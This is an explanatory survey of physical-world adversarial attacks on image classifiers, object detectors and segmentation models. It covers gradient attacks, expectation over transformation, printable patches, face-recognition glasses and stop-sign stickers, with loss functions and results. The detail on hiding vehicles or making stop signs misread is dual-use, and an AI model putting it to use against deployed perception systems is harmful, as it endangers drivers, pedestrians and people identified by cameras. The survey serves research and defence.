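# Physical-world adversarial attacks on object detection, semantic segmentation and natural language processing

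## The three tasks, and what a camera or microphone does to an attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, usually in a way that would not mislead a person. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation. In most studies, the attacker edits an input file directly. In a physical-world attack, the attacker changes something real, such as a road sign, a jacket or a sound played in a room, and the change reaches the model only through a camera, scanner or microphone. That object or sound is the perturbation's carrier.

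Physical-world attacks take different forms for different models. Object detectors find objects in an image and draw boxes around them. Semantic segmentation models label every pixel. Natural language processing models work on words, which in the physical world take the form of writing or sound.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea of adversarial attacks to a 1988 study by Kearns and Li and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, separate groups led by Szegedy and by Biggio independently used a model's own gradients to search for a change to the input that causes an error. Later work built on this method.

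### Searching for the change

Written as mathematics, the attacker solves an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, δ the perturbation, f the model and y the correct answer. L is the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from y. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while the attacker changes only the input to raise it. The limit ε keeps δ small. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual measures of its size: the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean length of the change (L2) and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞).

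The gradient shows, for every pixel at once, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss, and how steeply. This spares the attacker from trying out pixel values one at a time, which would be impractical in an image with many thousands of pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the gradient for a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, it raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. Projected gradient descent, a later and stronger attack, takes many small steps and brings the result back inside the limit after each one.

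Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes can fool a model. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, every weight has size 0.001, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the full brightness range. Changing one pixel moves the score by only 0.00001. But the attacker picks the sign of each change so that they all push the score the same way, and together they move it by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the correct answer led by 0.08, the model now gives the wrong one. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically shift the score by about 0.001. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

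Researchers still disagree about whether the number of pixels is the real cause. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data, whatever the size of the image. Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same pictures at several resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to build as resolution rose. They also found that real image classes occupy much smaller regions than the high-dimensional theories assume, so the result does not clearly support those theories. The arithmetic above holds whatever the cause, but it does not explain why the margin was only 0.08 to begin with.

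A limit of one hundredth per pixel suits an image file, where the attacker can set every pixel and wants the change to go unnoticed. It is a poor fit for a street scene because, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody can repaint the sky, so a physical attacker has to work on the object. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) drops the requirement that the change be invisible. Its patch may take any colours inside a bounded area and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. In the linear example, changing 200 pixels by 0.5 each moves the score by 0.1, the same as changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, and 200 pixels are 2% of the picture.

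### What each model puts out

Brown and colleagues attacked classifiers, which give one label for a whole picture, so a sufficiently striking patch can determine that label whatever else is in view. They expected detectors and segmentation models to label a patch made to look like a toaster as a toaster and still report the other objects. An attack on these models therefore has to be designed around their outputs.

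A detector first produces many candidate boxes. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes each box as having four numbers for position and size, a score for every class and, in some designs, an "objectness" score for whether the box contains anything. The detector then discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object, so a second filter, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and removes others that overlap it heavily. Some newer detectors, such as the transformer-based DETR, predict the final boxes directly and skip this second filter.

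To hide an object, an attack has to push the score of every box around it below the threshold, because if only the best box's score drops, the filters keep the next-best one. An attacker who wants a false detection needs only one box to pass the filters.

The standard accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A reported box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box passes a set threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a box generally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as one number per class, and mAP is the mean over classes and, in many studies, over several IoU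 thresholds. A fall in mAP means that a detector got worse, but doesn't distinguish whether it missed objects, reported ones that weren't there or mislabelled them.

A segmentation model scores every class at every pixel and picks the highest, with no boxes to filter. For a 1280 by 720 image, that means 921,600 classifications. The standard score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), applies the same overlap measure to whole regions. If the model labels 100 pixels as car, the car actually covers 100 pixels, and 80 pixels are in both regions, the IoU is 80 divided by the 120 pixels in either region, or 0.67. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes.

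One patch can attack both detection and segmentation. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a decal for vehicle roofs to hide the vehicle from a camera overhead. Their loss added two terms. The first measured how far the segmentation model's predicted probability of "vehicle" exceeded a chosen level at each pixel of the vehicle, and the second did the same for the detector's vehicle response at each location. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had found the vehicle in the clean picture, and they subtracted the success rate of an ordinary design of the same size. The subtraction matters because, in their simulated pictures, the detector RetinaNet missed 3.4% of vehicles carrying the ordinary decal, compared with 5.1% of those carrying the optimised one.

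Language models take tokens as input, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't change a word by 1%. NIST lists this discreteness as a main difficulty of attacking text, along with the need to preserve meaning, and attackers get around it by swapping whole tokens. In a physical attack, they can also target the character recognition system that reads printed text or the speech recognition system that transcribes speech, because images and sound can be changed slightly. Swapped words survive printing as long as the text stays legible, but a perturbation hidden in the ink or waveform has to survive printing or playback and then capture by the camera or microphone.

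### From file to object and back

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) divide the pattern's path to the model into manufacturing and re-sampling, and write the model's input as x + R(M(δ), c). Here δ is the pattern the attacker chooses, M is the process of making it, R is the process of capturing it again with a sensor, and c is the conditions at the moment of capture. The model receives only what remains of δ after M and R, and the attacker has little control over c.

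An attack pattern first degrades when it is printed, because printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scan with the original. The median colour error was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where the smallest difference people notice is about 1, and the scanned colours were about 46% less vivid. Smooth art paper holds a pattern better than rough paper.

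Distance removes fine detail from a pattern. Shrestha and colleagues used a decal 2 metres wide and 256 dots across, and each pixel of the overhead camera covered 5.6 centimetres of ground. About seven dots fell within the width of each pixel, so the camera averaged them into one colour. Viewing angle also compresses the pattern, motion and poor focus blur it, and sun or shade shifts all its colours at once.

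*ISPCloak* (2026) describes two sorts of noise at the camera sensor: shot noise, which depends on the amount of light, and read noise, which does not. An image signal processor then turns the raw signal into a picture through a series of non-linear steps. According to *All You Need is RAW* (2021), camera makers keep these steps proprietary, and they are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot compute a gradient through them and must use an approximation. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) criticises earlier physical attacks for assuming that optics and processing leave the pattern intact, and exploits the small differences between cameras to attack one type of camera at a time. If the system stores or transmits the picture, compression removes more fine detail.

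In the linear example, suppose that printing and photographing preserve 60% of the change. The shift in the score falls from 0.1 to 0.06, which is below the margin of 0.08, so the attack fails. A patch can shift the score enough to succeed despite the same loss. Changing 400 pixels by 0.5 would shift the score by 0.2 in the file and by 0.12 after printing and photographing, which is still above the margin.

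Printing and scanning weaken some attacks much more than others. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial images of ballot bubbles, the ovals that voters fill in. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels fooled two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, on every digital image but on none of the scans. An attack that instead limited the sum of all the changes kept almost all of its effect on a third network, CaiT, whose accuracy was 49.9% on the digital files and 50.1% on the scans. Kamal and colleagues cleaned the scans with a denoising network before classifying them, so printing and scanning may not account for all of the lost effect. They also found that the attacks whose printed noise most resembled the digital original were not the most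 effective, so an attack's success depends less on how much of its pattern survives than on whether the part the model responds to does.

Designing an attack for the printer does not always weaken it. When Shrestha and colleagues restricted their optimiser to the colours they had measured, the decal became clearly stronger against three of six conventional segmentation models and weaker against two of four detectors. The difference seemed to depend on which hues were available; the dullness of the colours did not explain it.

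Playing an audio attack aloud similarly alters the signal. A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies better than others, the walls of a room reflect delayed copies of the sound, other noises mix in, and the microphone adds its own distortion. These effects are absent when an attack is computed on a clean audio file.

Attackers can prepare for such variation by optimising an attack over many simulated conditions, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). However, *AdvScene* (2026) argues that most physical studies report results at only a handful of distances or viewpoints, although a moving camera passes through all the positions in between.

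### What the attacker wants and knows

Against a detector, a hiding attack makes the model miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not. A relabelling attack leaves the box in place but changes its class. Nguyen and colleagues add an attack on speed rather than accuracy, which floods the overlap filter with invented boxes so that the detector becomes too slow for real-time use. In segmentation, hiding and relabelling are the same, because every pixel must receive a class and a car can only be hidden by labelling its pixels as something else, such as road. An attack on a language system may aim for a false transcription, a wrong answer or an action nobody requested.

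A targeted attack aims to produce one particular wrong output, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. In their 2022 survey, Wang and colleagues consider targeted attacks harder. Goradel and colleagues found the added difficulty modest, and smaller still at high resolution, but they tested only classifiers working on digital image files.

How the attacker searches depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute its gradients. NIST recommends studying this case because it shows how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model but may still be able to send it inputs and read the scores or labels it returns. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to make with digital files,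 but with printed objects each one could require another print and another photograph.

The alternative is to attack a surrogate, a model the attacker has full knowledge of, and hope that the attack transfers to the real target. Attacks often do transfer, and NIST cites evidence that models trained for the same task learn partly overlapping decision boundaries. But similarity of design is a poor predictor of transfer. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their decal on the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, where it achieved a net success rate of 12.7% in simulation. The rate was 1.7% on the larger SegFormer-B2 but 59.6% on DeepLabv3-R101, which has an unrelated design and was not used in the optimisation. The target's weakness can evidently matter more than the attacker's knowledge of it.

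*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls transfer the most critical remaining hurdle for physical attacks, arguing that better rendering of light and surfaces has largely solved the problem of keeping an attack effective when it is photographed. That may be true of the painted vehicles it considers, but it is harder to accept in general. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decals, fixed them to die-cast model vehicles and photographed them, and recorded no successes. The test was small and could only put the true success rate below 13.3%, so it does not rule out the 12.1% that their simulation had predicted.

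## From image files to printed objects, 2016 to 2017

The first physical attacks targeted classifiers. Until 2016, researchers attacked neural networks for images by feeding them altered files directly. Nobody knew whether changes too small for a person to notice would still work after passing through a camera.

### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images would still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They altered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, printed them on an office printer, and photographed the pages roughly straight on with a phone in ordinary indoor light. They then cropped out the pictures and gave them to Inception v3, the classifier they had used to compute the attack. They did not adapt the perturbations to the printer or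 the camera.

They compared the fast gradient sign method with two iterative attacks. The basic iterative method changes each pixel by one brightness level at a time, and is equivalent to projected gradient descent, as Akhtar and Mian (2018) note in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. The least-likely-class method works in the same way but targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so that a dog is classified as an aeroplane rather than as another breed of dog.

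To measure survival, Kurakin and colleagues took the pictures that the network had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The destruction rate is the share of these that the network got right again after printing and photographing. These are the results when each attack could change a pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels:

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of altered prints | Accuracy on photographs of clean prints | Destruction rate |
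|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that was strongest on image files was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks rely on finer adjustments, which printing and photographing are more likely to erase. Another of their tests fits this explanation. They selected only pictures whose altered files fooled the network with at least 80% confidence, which should have made the attacks more likely to survive. The fast method's destruction rate fell to 5.1%, but the basic iterative method's rose to 60.0%, apparently because the network's high confidence on those files came from detail that was lost in printing and photographing. In simulations, changes in brightness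 and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks.

The network mislabelled almost two-thirds of the photographed pictures that had been altered with the fast method. It also mislabelled a fifth of the clean ones, so the attack itself added about 43 percentage points to the error rate. Each figure is based on about 100 pictures.

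*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six pictures and a newer phone. Printing destroyed the simple attacks' perturbations, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. The attacks worked again, often reducing accuracy to zero, when the attacker computed the loss from photographs of real prints and passed the gradient back to the image file as though printing had changed nothing. Six pictures are too few to overturn the 2016 result, but they suggest that it depended partly on the equipment and the pictures.

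### Spectacle frames

An attacker can also change fewer pixels by much larger amounts, as Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) did in *Accessorize to a Crime*, an attack on face recognition. In image files, they could fool a network by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 levels. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, which would obscure such a small change. So they confined the perturbation to a pair of glasses, whose frames covered about 6.5% of the picture and could be any colour. They printed the frames on glossy paper for about $0.22 a pair, and the wearer attached the print to real frames.

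The attacker may want the network to take them for a particular person (impersonation) or for anyone but themselves (dodging). For impersonation, the computer looks for the frame colours r that

minimise Σ<sub>x∈X</sub> loss(f(x + r), c) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r)

Here c is the target person, f is the network, and X is a set of 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer. The loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to c. Summing the loss over the set favours colours that work in many slightly different poses. Because glasses move on the nose, the attack also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees at each step. For dodging, the attack raises the loss for the wearer's own identity instead of lowering the loss for c.

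The other two terms deal with the camera and the printer. TV stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly colours change between neighbouring pixels:

TV(r) = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> √[(r<sub>i,j</sub> − r<sub>i+1,j</sub>)² + (r<sub>i,j</sub> − r<sub>i,j+1</sub>)²]

A grey pixel of brightness 0.5 whose two neighbours have brightness 0.9 and 0.2 contributes √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 to the total. If the neighbours have brightness 0.54 and 0.47, it contributes only 0.05. A camera blends sharp differences between adjacent pixels, so penalising these differences steers the search towards smooth patches that the camera can record. Smooth patches also look more like an ordinary design.

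NPS is the non-printability score. For a single pixel of colour q it is

NPS(q) = ∏<sub>p∈P</sub> |q − p|

where P is a set of colours that the printer can produce. The score multiplies the distances from q to every colour in the set, so a single exact match makes the whole product zero. Suppose the printer had only two greys, 0.2 and 0.6. A pixel of 0.6 would score 0.4 × 0 = 0, and a pixel of 0.9 would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The score for the frames is the sum over their pixels. To find P, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 colours they recorded to 30 representative ones. Since printers also shift the colours they can produce, they made a second correction after the search, replacing each colour with whichever one came out closest to it in print.

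Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of two networks, one trained to recognize 10 people and the other 143. When dodging, they escaped recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs. The success of impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target. Four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. In one of the four, a 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich. Real systems often reject matches below a set confidence. With such a threshold, the two weak impersonations never succeeded, and the success rate of the Jovovich impersonation fell from 88% to 48%.

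One wearer couldn't dodge the smaller network until he put on larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture. Sharif and colleagues guessed that this was because he was the only person photographed for training who wore glasses, so the network associated glasses with him. They took all the photographs in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance, and the wearers kept a neutral expression. An attacker walking past a street camera would face much more variation in lighting, distance and expression.

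### The objection from a moving car

A car's camera sees a road sign from a continuously changing distance and angle. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this variation was enough to defeat the physical attacks known at the time. They tested a traffic-sign classifier and YOLO, a fast object detector. They altered photographs of stop signs with three standard digital attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

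At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered with the iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%.

However, greater distance did not always weaken an attack. The fast method, aimed at the classifier, cut recognition from 67% to 47% at the shorter distance but from 30% to 7% at the longer one. Lu and colleagues attributed this to its coarser pattern, which is more visible from further away, and concluded that a perturbation works best at a particular distance.

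Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO processing two frames a second. In one run, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. A car that took a majority vote over recent frames would ignore such errors. They asked whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

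Lu and colleagues' evidence was weaker than their paper's title suggested. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs too, so an attack had few detections left to suppress. They acknowledged that their method wasted effort on parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs, and that they had tested angles only in a simple experiment. Most importantly, they computed each perturbation for a single fixed picture. They showed that such perturbations tend to fail when the view changes, but did not try to make one that accounted for such changes.

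### Optimising for many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did try. They introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which has this objective:

maximise over x′: E<sub>t∼T</sub>[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ·‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

Here x is the original image or surface texture, x′ is the altered version and y is the class the attacker wants. Each t is one way the object might appear in the model's input, for example rotated by 40 degrees, slightly dark and a little noisy. T is the range of these conditions, and E is the average over them. P is the probability the model assigns to y. The second term penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

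The attacker first decides which conditions to include and how widely each may vary. The computer draws a random batch of conditions, applies each to the current pattern and uses the model to compute the probability of the target class. It averages these probabilities and calculates how each point of the pattern should change to raise the average, taking the simulated rotation or lighting into account. It then makes a small change, draws new conditions and repeats the process.

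Suppose an attacker wants a pattern that works at three distances. Pattern A has success rates of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, averaging 0.40. Pattern B has success rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, averaging 0.63. Optimizing for the first distance alone would select A. EOT would select B because its average is higher, even though it is worse at the first distance.

The formula averages the logarithm of the model's probability, not the success rate, so a very low probability under one condition sharply lowers a pattern's score. If the numbers above are probabilities, A scores −1.54 and B scores −0.46. A third pattern with probabilities of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.01 has a plain average of 0.67, which is higher than B's, but it also scores −1.54 because of the 0.01 at one distance.

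For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering, the computation that turns a textured shape into a picture. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the texture, plus a constant. The weights give the effect of any change in the texture on the picture. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 renderings at a time, at least 8 of them new at each step. They also varied the colours at random to allow for 3D printing errors, so they needed no separate printability score.

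They tested the method on Inception v3, with target classes chosen at random. Across 1,000 flat images, the model gave the target label under 96.4% of simulated conditions on average. For 200 simulated 3D objects the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for some objects. They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. The model labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2. For the baseball, the corresponding figures were 59, 31 and 10. The model had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

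Two objects are a small sample, but they show that a perturbation can work from many sides and in different light, which answers the question Lu and colleagues had raised about angle. The evidence on distance is more limited, because the camera's distance in the simulations for the printed objects varied by only 20%, from 2.5 to 3.0 units, while Lu and colleagues had tripled theirs. EOT offers no guarantee outside the range of conditions the attacker chooses. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a more visible perturbation, and that no perturbation will work if the range is too wide.

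### A patch for any scene

The turtle's pattern suits one turtle. Brown and colleagues applied EOT to the background as well, so that one sticker would work in any scene. Their patch p is the one that

maximises E<sub>x∼X, t∼T, l∼L</sub>[log P(y | A(p, x, l, t))]

where A is the operation that scales and rotates the patch by t and pastes it into the picture x at the place l. Because the average runs over many pictures and places, the search can't rely on what surrounds the patch. It has to find a pattern that attracts the target label almost by itself. The attacker need not see the scene in advance and could share the pattern online for other people to print. The glasses had also confined large changes to a small area, but each pair suited one wearer facing the camera. *PatchCleanser* (2021) credits Brown and colleagues with the first patch attack and mentions a concurrent attack, LaVAN,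 that worked only on digital images.

Brown and colleagues argue that because a classifier assigns only one label to each image, it learns to detect the most salient item, and that a patch can be more salient to the classifier than any real object. When they placed a patch designed to be classified as a toaster next to a banana on a table, the output of the classifier VGG16 changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

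To see whether a patch would transfer, they trained it on four models and tested it on a fifth, pasting it into 400 pictures at each of several sizes. It worked far better than a photograph of a real toaster, though it had to cover more of the picture than an attack tailored to one image and one model. A version disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of the effect.

The physical evidence is more limited, consisting of the tabletop demonstration and a test on a phone app whose model had not been used to make the patch. In the app test, the printed patch worked only if it filled a large part of the view. Brown and colleagues suspected that the printed patch did worse than the digital one because they had not included a printability term.

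### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, went back to the road sign. They wanted stickers for an existing, full-sized stop sign that would make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit and that passers-by would take for graffiti. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for the perturbation δ that

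minimises λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E<sub>x∼X</sub>[J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y)]

M is a mask, a grid with a 1 wherever a sticker may go and a 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by it removes any change outside the stickers. The first term keeps the change small, and the second is the non-printability score that Sharif and colleagues introduced. In the third, J is the loss for the target class y, averaged over pictures x of the sign. T fits the stickers to each picture, so they tilt if the sign appears tilted.

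The set X mixes synthetic changes with real photographs of signs taken at various distances and angles and in different light. Eykholt and colleagues argued that simulation alone, as in EOT, can miss physical effects that nobody thought to include. The disadvantage, as Athalye and colleagues pointed out, is having to take and prepare many photographs of each object.

They found that the stickers' position mattered and used the optimiser to choose it. They first let the perturbation cover the entire sign but penalised the total size of the changes (the L1 norm), which pushes most of them to zero. The remaining changes marked the areas where the classifier was most sensitive. They drew the mask around those areas and ran the optimiser again.

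They mainly attacked LISA-CNN, a small network they had trained on 17 kinds of US road sign, which was 91% accurate on its test set. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A wrong label counted only if the classifier had labelled a clean sign correctly from the same position. Black and white stickers produced the target label in all 15 pictures, and stickers shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" produced it in two-thirds.

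The margin was sometimes narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the network gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. Only the close-up pictures included the steepest angles, and all the pictures from 25 feet or farther were head-on.

For the moving tests, they fixed a phone to a car and drove towards the sign on a straight road at up to 20 mph, recording from about 250 feet (76 metres) away and classifying every tenth frame. The black and white stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of these frames, while the network classified a clean sign correctly in every frame. Similar stickers for a second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, succeeded in 80% of stationary pictures and 87.5% of moving frames. At these rates, the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed as a safeguard would produce the wrong label.

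Eykholt and colleagues had, however, cropped every frame to the sign by hand, to match the pictures they had used in the optimisation. When they cropped at random, keeping most or all of the sign in view, the stickers produced the target label in about 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, and any misreading of a stop sign is dangerous. In a car, a detector has to find the sign first, and Eykholt and colleagues left attacks on detectors to a separate paper.

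## Stop signs and the dispute over object detectors, 2017 to 2019

Eykholt and colleagues had tested their RP2 stickers only on classifiers that received cropped pictures of the sign. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the uncropped photographs and drive-by videos of the RP2 signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The RP2 team then supplied full-resolution videos, on which YOLO did even better. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they thought the effect was too strong to need significance testing.

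### Why a detector might resist

Lu and colleagues thought the cropping explained much of the difference. Cropping tightly around a sign and stretching the image to a fixed size removes most of the slant and makes a sign 40 feet away fill the picture as one 5 feet away does, only less sharply. The classifiers were therefore never tested on most of the changes in view that the attack seemed to survive.

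The cropped pictures were also only 32 by 32 pixels. YOLO divided a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, so each prediction used at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many. At low resolution, an attacker may need to change fewer pixels to confuse the model.

A detector's boxes are also imprecise. A box of the right size can be off to the side by a third of the sign's width and still reach the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. The pattern therefore has to work in many positions relative to the box. YOLO uses information from outside the box too, so the surroundings can help identify the sign.

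The success of the RP2 signs also puzzled Lu and colleagues on theoretical grounds. A network that is accurate on ordinary pictures should get only a small part of the space of possible pictures wrong. For a sign to fool the network at many distances and angles, the errors would have to form a continuous region in that space, following the way the picture changes as the camera moves. Training on many views of each object might produce such a region, but Lu and colleagues preferred the simpler explanation that the cropping had removed distance and slant from the test. Athalye and colleagues' 3D-printed turtle suggests that networks can have such regions of error, at least when the distance is roughly fixed.

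Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune. They called finding such an object, or proving it impossible, an important problem. Their experiment in effect tested whether the RP2 signs transferred to detectors, since the RP2 team had not designed them to fool one. Much of the effort in Lu and colleagues' own July attack had gone into irrelevant outputs, so a fairer test needed a loss function written for a detector.

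### Loss functions for many boxes

Hiding an object from a detector is harder than fooling a classifier, because the attack must suppress every box on the object. Suppose that 50 candidate boxes cover a stop sign, and that an attack has a 98% chance of pushing each box's score below the detection threshold. If the boxes were independent, all 50 would fall below it in only 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36%, of pictures, and the detector would report the sign in the other 64%. Real boxes overlap and share most of their pixels, so they tend to fail together, and the attacker's chances are better than 36%.

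The same arithmetic helps an attacker who wants a false detection. If each of 50 boxes had a 2% chance of passing the threshold, at least one would pass in 64% of pictures.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, wrote a hiding loss for YOLO v2, a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. YOLO v2 divides the picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each, 1,805 in all, with probabilities for 80 classes. The attacker looks for the pattern that minimises

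J<sub>hide</sub> = max<sub>s,b</sub> P(s, b, stop sign)

where P is the stop-sign probability of box b in cell s. Each step lowers the score of whichever box is currently the highest, until even that one is below the threshold. An average over all the boxes could mislead the optimiser. If 49 boxes score 0.02 and one scores 0.60, the average is only 0.03, but a detector with a threshold of 0.25 still finds the sign. If all 50 score 0.20, the average is much higher and the detector finds nothing.

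For an appearing attack, Eykholt and colleagues first increased the detector's confidence that a box contained some object until it passed 0.2, then increased the probability that the object was a stop sign. The detector kept any box for which the product of the two numbers was at least 0.1, so a stop-sign probability above 0.5 was enough.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, combined the two aims in one loss:

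J<sub>appear</sub> = 1 − C + β·Σ<sub>j</sub>(p<sub>j</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>)²

C is the object confidence of the box at the pattern's position, p<sub>j</sub> is the predicted probability of class j, and y<sub>j</sub> is the value the attacker wants for it. The weight β balances the two parts. Because the pattern shifts in the picture as the camera moves, the computer must find the right box for each frame.

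Faster R-CNN works in two stages. Its first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and its second stage classifies each region and refines its box. To make it report a stop sign as something else, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked every proposal at once:

J<sub>relabel</sub> = (1/m)·Σ<sub>i</sub> L(F(r<sub>i</sub>), y′)

Here r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>m</sub> are the proposed regions, F is the second-stage classifier, and the loss L is small when F assigns a region the target class y′. Chen and colleagues averaged this loss over many backgrounds, sizes and positions, as in EOT, and added a penalty for differences from a real stop sign's appearance.

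Faster R-CNN discards overlapping proposals in a step that has no useful gradient, so at each iteration Chen and colleagues ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and computed the gradient through the second stage alone. They found this approximation good enough. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that two-stage detectors are generally harder to attack than one-stage detectors, partly because their features each depend on a smaller area of the picture, so a local change affects fewer of them.

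### A sign that disappeared against trees

In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the October critique's four authors, published an attack of the kind they had been unable to find. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they filmed 22 approaches to real stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand so that the computer could fit one pattern onto the sign in every frame. The computer then changed the pattern in steps of one brightness level to lower the average score of the boxes that Faster R-CNN labelled as stop signs. The average excluded other boxes, which would have diluted it. They found that lowering the average worked slightly better than lowering the maximum.

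A faint change was enough to fool Faster R-CNN on a single picture, but fooling it from many views took large, obvious changes to the sign. Three such patterns worked well in image files, where the detector found the ordinary sign in every frame but the altered versions in only 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 frames.

Lu and colleagues then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real 30-inch (76 cm) sign and filmed it while driving past. The first two patterns had little effect. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for an ordinary sign nearby. With the third pattern, by far the most extreme, it detected the sign in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the ordinary sign. The comparison may understate the attack's effect because the ordinary sign was smaller, at 20 inches, and so probably harder to detect.

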